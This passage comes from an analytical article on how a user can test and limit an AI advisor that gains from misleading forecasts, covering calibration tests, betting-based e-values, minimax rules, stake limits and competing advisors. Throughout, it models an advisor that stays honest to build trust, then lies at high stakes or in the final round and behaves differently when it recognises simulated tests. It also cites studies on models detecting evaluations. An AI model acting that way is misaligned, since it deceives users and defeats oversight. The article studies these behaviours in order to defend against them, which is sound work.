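No test of the advisor's record can protect the user from its first lie. The user has only earlier rounds to go on when deciding whether to trust a forecast, and until that lie the advisor has behaved exactly like an honest one. If a test passes honest advisors 99% of the time at that point, it also passes this one 99% of the time. The outcome adds little evidence afterwards, because the purchase fails with probability 0.7 and would have failed with probability 0.6 even if the forecast had been true.

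A penalty deters the advisor only while there are later rounds in which to impose it. If an advisor forecast 0.4 in each of its last ten high-stakes rounds, an exact test of those rounds would catch it only about 3% of the time.

A recalibration layer also reacts late, because it can correct a bias only after the bias appears in the outcomes. Suppose an advisor correctly forecasts 0.5 in 100 high-stakes rounds, then keeps forecasting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.3. A layer that averages all past outcomes for this forecast will still estimate the success rate at 0.4 or more until the advisor has lied about 100 times, and by then the user has lost 1,000. A longer honest record would delay the correction further. A layer that used only the last 25 outcomes would react after about 13 lies, but it would also wrongly lower an honest forecast of 0.5 to below 0.4 about one time in nine.

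### When the user never sees what they turned down

So far we have assumed that the user sees every outcome, but often they wouldn't see the outcomes of contracts they declined. A lender, for example, doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

If the user sees outcomes only for contracts they buy, an advisor that wants them to decline can lie without leaving evidence. Suppose it forecasts 0.3 for 100 contracts whose success probability is 0.6. The user declines and misses an expected gain of 20, and no outcome contradicts the forecast. Lies that lead to a purchase still leave evidence. But if the user stops trusting the advisor and declines every large purchase, the record of those purchases stops growing, and they can't tell whether the advisor has since become honest.

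The user can get the missing outcomes by sometimes acting against the advice. If the true probability is 0.3, as forecast, buying one of the 100 contracts reveals the outcome for an expected loss of 0.1. The 265 outcomes needed for a tolerance of 0.1 would cost about 27. If the purchase is all or nothing, as with a loan or an operation, the same outcomes would cost 2,650. The user should pick the rounds at random after hearing the forecast, so the advisor can't prepare for them.

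*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops a test for miscalibration that doesn't require outcomes. It checks whether a forecaster's answers to logically related questions are consistent with each other. This could catch an advisor that gives both success and failure a probability of 0.3, but not one whose false forecasts are consistent.

### Tests that can stop at any time

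A user who can't prevent the first lie can still try to limit the number of later lies by checking the record often, but a Hoeffding test then needs many more rounds.

*Testing by betting* stays valid however often the user checks. The user starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the advisor's forecasts in each round. To look for forecasts that are too high, the user picks a bet size $\lambda_t$ before seeing the outcome and updates the wealth to

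$$W_t=W_{t-1}\bigl[1+\lambda_t\,(p_t-y_t)\bigr].$$

The bet size can range from 0 to $1/(1-p_t)$, so the wealth never becomes negative. If the forecast is the true probability, $p_t-y_t$ is zero on average, so no betting strategy has an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has a probability of at most $\delta$ of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$. A user who accepts a 1% risk of a false accusation can therefore check after every round and reject the advisor as soon as the wealth reaches 100.

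Against a forecast of 0.4 when the truth is 0.3, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 7/6 after a failure and by 3/4 after a success. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by

$$0.7\ln\tfrac76+0.3\ln\tfrac34\approx 0.0216$$

per round on average. Reaching 100 takes about 213 high-stakes rounds, in which the user loses an expected 2,130. A Hoeffding test that allows for a check after every round needs about 580. If the advisor forecasts 0.5 instead, the best bet takes about 56 rounds. The user doesn't know the true probability and so can't pick the best bet exactly, but can split the starting wealth among several bet sizes, and the average is still a valid test.

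Statisticians call such a measure of evidence an *e-value* if its expected value is at most 1 when the forecasts are calibrated. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed e-values for probability forecasts in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. In their simulations, these e-values detected miscalibration about as well as existing tests that require a fixed evaluation period.

Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, use the same kind of betting to audit quantile forecasts, such as a level that sales should stay below 70% of the time. The bets can depend on details the auditor can see. On simulated sales with correct forecasts, the tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. They then audited the forecasting model Chronos-2 on sales from 1,115 shops. Bets that took account of promotions or Saturdays exposed errors in the middle quantiles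 far more often than bets that ignored such details, which rarely exposed any.

They also prove that if forecasts are calibrated given what the auditor can see, no bet the auditor can make tends to grow, even if someone with more information could easily show the forecasts are wrong. The contract user should therefore bet specifically on the large purchases. But if only the advisor can tell the good large purchases from the bad ones, betting, like multicalibration, can't detect errors that depend on that difference.

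A betting test also works only if the lies continue. Antonov and colleagues prove that their test will eventually reject a forecaster whose bias persists from some round onwards, or at least adds up fast enough, but this guarantee doesn't cover a single lie. An honest start can delay detection. If the advisor correctly forecasts 0.4 in 100 high-stakes rounds while the user makes the bets described above, the user's wealth will typically shrink to about a tenth, and recovering that loss takes about 105 rounds of lies. In the general worst-case bound, every honest round at the start adds more than 16 rounds to the guaranteed detection time. The user can reduce the delay by reserving part of the starting wealth for bets that begin later, though each of those bets then has to grow more before the total reaches 100.

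### Acting cautiously on thin evidence

While the evidence is thin, the user doesn't have to take the forecasts at face value. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out how a cautious user should act when the forecasts are known to pass certain calibration tests and nothing else is known about them. Let $q(v)$ be the true success rate after a forecast of $v$, and let $Q$ be the set of all functions $q$ that are consistent with those tests. The *minimax rule* picks the plan of action with the best worst case:

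$$\max_{a(\cdot)}\ \min_{q\in Q}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a(p),q(p))\bigr].$$

If the forecasts have passed no tests, any success rate is possible, and the contract user should decline everything. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the success rate $q(v)$ must equal $v$, and the rule is the best response.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that exact decision calibration is enough to make the best response minimax optimal, and that adding more tests doesn't change this, so the rule doesn't keep getting less cautious as the forecasts pass further tests. For a user with fixed payoffs, decision calibration ensures that the best response earns exactly what the forecasts imply, whichever $q$ in $Q$ is the true one. The forecasts might be exactly right, and in that case no plan earns more than the best response. So no other plan can have a better worst case.

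When the tests are weaker, the user should act on a more pessimistic belief than the forecast. Suppose the user knows only that the advisor is calibrated on average over all forecasts between 0.3 and 0.5. The minimax rule replaces every forecast in this range with their average. If two thirds of them are 0.3 and one third are 0.5, the average is 0.37, and the user should decline even when the forecast is 0.5.

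Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of the rule on bike rentals and California house prices. They trained a small neural network to forecast each quantity, and a simulated user chose between three levels of staffing or investment. The rule assumed only that the forecast errors were uncorrelated with the forecasts, which ordinary training to minimise squared error roughly ensures. The researchers then changed the outcomes to be as harmful as possible to one policy or the other, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

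| Average payoff | Best response | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes, worst case for minimax rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Housing, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Housing, worst case for minimax rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

Caution lowered the user's payoff by about 2% on ordinary bike data and 4% on ordinary housing data. In the worst case for the best response, it raised the payoff by about 5% on bike data and 7% on housing data.

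But the payoffs in the table are averages, and the minimax rule protects an average too. Suppose an advisor forecasts 0.6 in 10,000 rounds with equal stakes, one of which is certain to fail. If the true probability in the others is very slightly above 0.6, the advisor is exactly decision calibrated. Under the theorem, the user should then buy every time, including in the round that is certain to fail. If that round had much higher stakes than the others, the user would need separate calibration at that level of stakes, which one outcome can't establish.

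The theorem also assumes exact calibration, but a short record can only show that the bias is probably within some tolerance $a$. As a precaution, the user can subtract $a$ from every forecast and buy only if the result is still at least 0.4. After 100 comparable rounds with no measured bias, $a$ is 0.16, so the forecast has to be at least 0.56. With seven or fewer comparable rounds, no forecast is high enough. An advisor can respond by exaggerating more, but a forecast of 0.56 when the truth is 0.3 is a bias of 0.26, and the Hoeffding tolerance falls to that level after 40 rounds instead of 265. If the advisor is honest, the precaution makes the user miss good contracts. Turning down 100 contracts with a success probability of 0.5 would forgo an expected gain of 10.

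### Limiting the stakes

The user could instead buy fewer contracts. The expected loss from a mistaken purchase is at most the stakes times the bias. If $n$ comparable rounds show no measured bias and the next round is like them, the bias is probably at most $a$. To keep the expected loss in that round to at most $L$, the user should therefore limit the stakes to

$$s\le\frac{L}{a}=L\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln(2/\delta)}}.$$

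If the record shows a positive bias, the user should add it to $a$. The table uses a false-alarm risk of 1% and an acceptable expected loss of 10.

| Comparable rounds | Tolerance $a$ | Lowest forecast to act on, with the margin | Largest stakes, without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 61 |
| 265 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 194 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 614 |

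Because the limit grows only with the square root of the record, doubling the stakes takes four times as many rounds.

The user may care more about the total loss than about the loss in one round. If $n$ approved rounds with stakes $s$ pass the test, the bound limits the total loss that has actually occurred to $s\,a\,n$. For 100 purchases of 100 contracts each, the limit is about 1,630. Limiting each purchase to 30 contracts lowers it to about 490.

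Both calculations judge the advisor by its record, so an advisor can raise its own limit by staying honest and then lie in the next round at higher stakes. A fixed limit doesn't rise with the record. Each contract costs 0.4, so a user who never buys more than 100 contracts can't lose more than 40 in a round, even if the forecast is fabricated. This works only if the user can choose how much to buy, and some decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, are all or nothing. The user also gives up some profit when the advice is honest. With a limit of 30 contracts, they miss an expected gain of 14 whenever 100 contracts are on offer at a success probability of 0.6.

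### Evidence from small and simulated rounds

The contract user has 9,900 routine rounds, which would be enough for a tolerance of 0.016 if the advisor were equally honest at all stakes. But the advisor in the running example tells the truth in nearly all of the routine rounds and lies in the 100 high-stakes rounds. The user could assume that the bias differs between small and large purchases by at most $\Delta$, and add $\Delta$ to the tolerance. But estimating $\Delta$ requires data from large purchases, and the user has too few of them.

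The user could also simulate large purchases by giving the advisor old cases whose outcomes the user knows but the advisor doesn't. If the advisor can't tell these cases from real ones, each is as informative as a real high-stakes round, and the user loses nothing when the advisor lies.

Simulated rounds can still be useful if the advisor recognises only some of them, but the user needs to run more. Suppose the advisor mistakes a fifth of the simulated rounds for real ones, and lies by 0.1 only when it believes a round is real. The average bias in the simulated rounds is then 0.02, and the user needs 25 times as many of them, or about 6,600 instead of 265. An advisor that recognises every simulated round will pass no matter how many the user runs.

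In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time. But models that recognise a test don't necessarily act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and co-authors in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%.

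A model may recognize a simulation by its high stakes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models are probably not yet used for many of the high-stakes tasks in its tests, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test. The contract user has a similar problem if real offers of 10,000 contracts almost never occur. Reusing details from real offers would help, but only for kinds of purchase that have come up before.

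### Advisors with different aims

A second advisor can provide evidence about the current round before the user acts. If one advisor earns a commission on purchases and another gains when the user declines, a disagreement between them is a reason for the user to investigate or stay out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies when competition between such advisors gives the user advice as good as a single advisor who shares the user's aims would give.

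Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs, plus a constant, is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff for every action and outcome. Geometrically, the user's payoff function lies close to the *convex hull* of the advisors'. In one example, drug companies provide AI systems that advise a doctor. Each company wants patients to recover but also to sell its own drug. If all the companies take part, their sales interests can cancel out in the average, leaving only their shared interest in patients' recovery.

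For the contract user, one advisor might value a purchase at $s(y-0.3)$, which is the user's payoff plus a commission of 0.1 per contract. Another might value it at $s(y-0.5)$ because it loses 0.1 per contract when the user buys. The average of the two is $s(y-0.4)$, the user's payoff. Advisors that all earn the commission would not meet the condition, however many there are, because every weighted average of their payoffs would still include the commission. Advisors that care only about commissions also fail, even if their interests are opposed, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether the contract succeeds.

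In the basic model, each advisor commits to a rule for how it will converse. The user knows these rules, talks to all the advisors and uses what the conversations reveal to choose an action. Collina and colleagues study *Nash equilibria*, in which no advisor can gain by changing only its own rule. They prove that if a perfectly aligned advisor could lead the user to the best action, the user's expected payoff in equilibrium is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what that advisor would provide.

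In the proof, if one advisor switched to giving fully helpful advice, the user would take the best action, whichever advisor had switched. In equilibrium no advisor gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the user could have gained at most $2\varepsilon$.

A second version covers a user who honestly reports their beliefs and sometimes chooses a slightly worse action. It adds error terms and requires the user's knowledge and the advisors' knowledge to partly overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. In a third version, the user evaluates all the advisors and then works only with the one that gives the highest expected payoff. The $2\varepsilon$ bound then holds even if a perfectly aligned advisor couldn't lead the user to the best action.

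Collina and colleagues checked the convex-hull condition by having a language model rate moral scenarios and films under 100 variations of a prompt. The best weighted average of these ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single variation on the moral scenarios, and about 71% less on the films. An unweighted average did worse than the best single variation on the films, so the weights matter. The researchers also simulated small markets of up to six advisors. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second advisor usually improved the user's results greatly.

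The guarantee is an average over all the rounds that might occur, so it doesn't generally hold for each round. The theory scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the permitted shortfall is 0.02, which would allow the worst possible result in 2% of rounds. Only 1% of the contract user's rounds are high-stakes, so all of them could go as badly as possible without violating the guarantee. The guarantee does hold for each kind of round when $\varepsilon$ is zero and a perfectly aligned advisor could lead the user to the best action. The user's average payoff is then the highest possible, so there can be no shortfall in any kind of round with a positive probability, however small.

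Even then, the result depends on the advisors being in equilibrium, and it doesn't rule out a group of advisors gaining by changing their rules together. It also depends on the user knowing the rules. If an advisor's rule were "Be honest until 10,000 contracts are on offer", a user who knew it would ignore that advisor when the offer came. Collina and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume commitment for AI models with fixed weights and little memory between sessions, but that analyses without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents change and remember more over time.

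## What experiments and deployments have measured

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 participants for an online card game, which is the closest test of conditional calibration with real people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could revise their guess. A correct guess earned a point worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

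### Forecasts that take account of the user's own belief

The AI's forecasts were calibrated only when averaged over two kinds of pile. For every forecast, one kind had more red cards than the forecast implied, and the other had fewer by the same amount. The researchers showed one group of participants too few red cards from the redder piles and too many from the blacker ones. As a result, when the AI's forecast was the same, these participants tended to be less confident of red when red was more likely.

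Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a user who becomes more willing to act as either their own confidence or the AI's rises may never find the best policy, even with perfectly calibrated forecasts. This is because the best policy can require acting at lower confidence and holding back at higher confidence. Multicalibration solves this problem if the groups are defined by the user's own confidence level.

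To test this, a fourth group of participants saw cards biased in the same way as the misled group's, but with corrected AI forecasts. The researchers fitted the correction to rounds played by 302 of the 703 participants. They sorted these rounds into 20 cells, using four levels of human confidence and five bins of AI forecast, then replaced each forecast with the average share of red cards in its cell. They used the true shares, which are less noisy than the colours drawn but which a real user wouldn't know.

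The table shows the results. The *alignment error* measures how far the chance of red falls when both the participant and the AI are more confident of red. It should be zero.

| Cards shown | AI forecasts | Average alignment error | Largest alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, given the AI's forecast | original | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading, given the AI's forecast | multicalibrated | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
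| Unbiased | original | 0.00030 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerating the difference between piles | original | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 0.090 |

Multicalibration cut the average alignment error to about a third, while the ECE hardly changed. Among the three groups with the original forecasts, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest ECE, so checking only overall calibration would not have revealed the misalignment.

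Decisions improved much less. With the corrected forecasts, participants whose first guess was the less common colour switched to the better one about 2 percentage points more often, though the evidence for this effect was weak. Those who started with the better colour also ended with it about 2 points more often, and the evidence for this was very strong. In the other two groups with the original forecasts, participants switched from a bad first guess to the better colour at least 15 points more often than in the misled group. But they had seen different cards, so better alignment may not explain the whole difference.

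Another experiment suggests that well-calibrated forecasts are not always best for teaching people to judge for themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, first with a classifier that was 94% accurate and then without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original forecasts, which were less confident than its accuracy warranted, another saw recalibrated forecasts, and a third saw only its classifications.

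Only the first group became better calibrated. The calibration component of their squared error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because they gave less extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose by about three points in all three groups. Calibrated advice did not improve this kind of independent judgement here, which users need to decide when to overrule an advisor.

### Multicalibration as a correction step

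Most other measurements concern classifiers, with groups defined by attributes such as age or race. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the results with those from ordinary training and from older corrections that apply a single curve to all forecasts.

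On tabular data such as census records, multicalibration did little for models that were already well calibrated overall. It typically reduced the error in the worst group by 0.01 or less, although on mortgage applications it reduced it by 0.03 to 0.07. Poorly calibrated models improved more, but older calibration methods often helped them nearly as much.

A correction can also increase the worst group's calibration error and reduce accuracy. On a medical survey of roughly 10,000 people, a simple neural network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 overall and 0.106 in its worst group. The original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues lowered the overall ECE to 0.019, but it raised the worst group's ECE to 0.122 and reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

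Multicalibration was more useful for large image and language models. It reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in tissue images. In another case, the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments, with groups such as comments that mention Muslims. Multicalibration lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.043. Isotonic regression, an older method that fits one increasing curve to all forecasts and ignores the groups, lowered it more, to 0.032.

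The correction usually needs data that the model has not trained on. Hansen and colleagues tried holding out between 5% and 100% of the training data. For a neural network on the mortgage data, the worst-group error was lowest with 40% held out, but accuracy was about 2% lower than with 10% held out, where it was highest. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) used 60% of about 200,000 census records for training, 30% for the correction and 10% for evaluation. The same split of the contract user's 10,000 rounds would leave about 30 high-stakes rounds for fitting a correction and 10 for checking it.

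When groups are small, whether a correction seems to work can depend on the error measure. For a decision tree on the medical survey, the worst-group error before correction was 0.261 by ordinary ECE but 0.166 by a smoothed version. After one correction, it was about 0.155 by both measures. Hansen and colleagues found that the two measures converge as groups get larger.

### Multicalibration in production

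The largest reported deployment is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs in hundreds of the company's models and doesn't require anyone to list the groups. The method trains decision trees on the features and the model's own forecast to find combinations of the two where the model is biased, and corrects those errors. It repeats this until results on held-out data stop improving.

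On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% over a large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. For groups people specified in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, barely more than the 51% for a rival method with direct access to those groups. The gains ranged from 3% and 4% on the two smallest datasets to 93% on one of the two largest, which had 3.2 million records.

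The researchers then tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use at Meta. In randomised comparisons, it significantly outperformed a standard single-curve correction on 24 of them. On a second platform, it improved the ECE of 86% of 120 models. In a later sample of 65 models, however, it raised the ECE of the worst-affected tenth by at least 26%. Most of the earlier failures the researchers examined came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. They also warn that MCGrad can make forecasts worse when conditions change after training.

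These production figures come from the company's own staff and measure performance over all cases together. They don't show whether forecasts improved in any particular group, let alone a rare one.

The measure used on the public datasets divides each group's error by the amount expected from chance. This is a sensible way to find reliable evidence of miscalibration, but it doesn't show how large the error is. In the contract example, a forecast of 0.4 in the 100 high-stakes rounds has a bias of 0.1 and scores about 2. A bias of 0.01 across the 9,900 routine rounds gets the same score. Multiplying a group's bias by its share of the rounds would make the high-stakes error look even smaller. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own measure.

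MCGrad's default settings would also keep it from treating the high-stakes rounds as a separate group. Each final branch of a tree must contain at least 160 training cases, so no branch could consist of only those 100 rounds. Lowering the minimum would allow such a branch but increase the risk of fitting noise.

### Advice over several messages

The maze experiments by Shi and colleagues measured calibration given what the other agent had just reported. In one set of tests, they trained small networks to cooperate and then distorted the networks' messages. When they distorted only the stated confidence, a correction based on the current message recovered much of the lost performance. When they also pulled each message towards the previous one, a correction that used both messages recovered nearly all of it.

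They then fitted corrections for four GPT models on 100 mazes and tested them on 30 others. After four rounds of messages, the corrected probabilities at least doubled the average success rate. However, the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced a model's forecast with even odds on down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. This rule worked about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

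The crude rule fails whenever the right move is up or left. It improves average performance by getting the rare cases wrong, which could be disastrous for a user whose high-stakes rounds are rare.

In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), the AI gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. The person proposes a set, the AI replies with its own, and they can repeat this several times. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may leave out the right answer when the person already had it, and another for when the person had missed it. After each problem, an algorithm adjusts how inclusive the AI's sets are to keep within these limits.

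The researchers tested this with 50 people in 1,000 interactions. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. The AI saw a noisy version of the picture. With a 5% limit on the first kind of error, participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's sets included it and 35.3% of the time when they did not.

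Hard pictures may explain part of that gap, since both people and the AI make more mistakes on them. Comparing participants randomly assigned to different limits avoids this problem. Those whose AI had a 30% limit abandoned correct answers more often than those whose AI had a 5% limit.

The algorithm's guarantee holds however the AI and the person behave, so it would cover an AI with its own aims. But it limits the error rate across all problems, so a 5% limit could still allow an error in every high-stakes one. Running a separate copy of the algorithm on high-stakes problems would fix this. By the paper's formula, that copy could keep the error rate over 100 such problems to 7%, if it adjusted quickly.

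That is far better than any calibration guarantee for so few rounds, but only because the algorithm can always widen a set until it contains every possible answer. For a contract, the set "success or failure" is always correct but doesn't help the user decide whether to buy. The algorithm also doesn't limit the AI's written messages, which could mislead the user even when the sets are correct.

### The missing experiment

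None of these studies had an advisor that gained from misleading the user. Some used data from fields such as medicine and lending, but the stakes did not vary between cases, and no study counted errors separately for high-stakes rounds.

| Study | Source of the advice | What each case counts for | How the study grouped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | AI with forecasts set by the researchers | one point | by human and AI confidence |
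| *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* | image classifier | the same | by forecast |
| Hansen and colleagues | trained classifiers | the same | by personal attributes or topic |
| Tax and colleagues | trained classifiers | the same | by features in public data, not in production |
| Shi and colleagues | cooperating models | the same | by current and previous message |
| Noorani and colleagues | AI assistant | the same | by whether the person had the right answer |

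A modified card game could supply the missing evidence. Participants would decide whether to buy contracts that cost 0.4 each and pay 1 if the card is red. Most rounds would offer one contract and a few would offer 100, with the number announced before the advisor speaks. The advisor would know the share of red cards in the pile and earn a commission on every purchase, but would lose its commission whenever it failed a calibration test.

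The researchers would train the commission-paid advisor by trial and error against simulated users, to see whether it discovers pooling without being told how to cheat. They would train other advisors the same way but pay them a flat fee, so that any difference between the two groups would come from the commission and not from ordinary forecasting errors. Each advisor would face one of several tests, such as overall expected calibration error, calibration at each level of stakes, or zero bias for each combination of action and stakes. All of an advisor's rounds depend on the same learned strategy, so each test would need several independently trained advisors.

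The main result would be the user's expected loss in the high-stakes rounds, compared with the loss under honest advice. The researchers could calculate this exactly because they know what is in each pile. The calibration test should use only the colours drawn, because a real user would have nothing else. If the test combined participants' records, thirty people playing ten high-stakes rounds each would provide the roughly 300 rounds that an exact test needs to catch a forecast of 0.4 reliably.

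Each advisor should also face automated users that always play the best response. If the advisor passes the test for action and stakes with a true bias of at most 0.05, these users' expected loss on each high-stakes purchase is at most 5. If human participants lose more than that, they must be departing from the best response, for example by buying when the forecast is below 0.4.

Two further variations would test the limits of these safeguards. In the first, only the advisor would see a feature that distinguishes good large purchases from bad ones, to measure how much it gains by pooling the two within the high-stakes group. In the second, the advisor would know which round is the last, to show whether advisors trained under each test learn to wait until then to lie.
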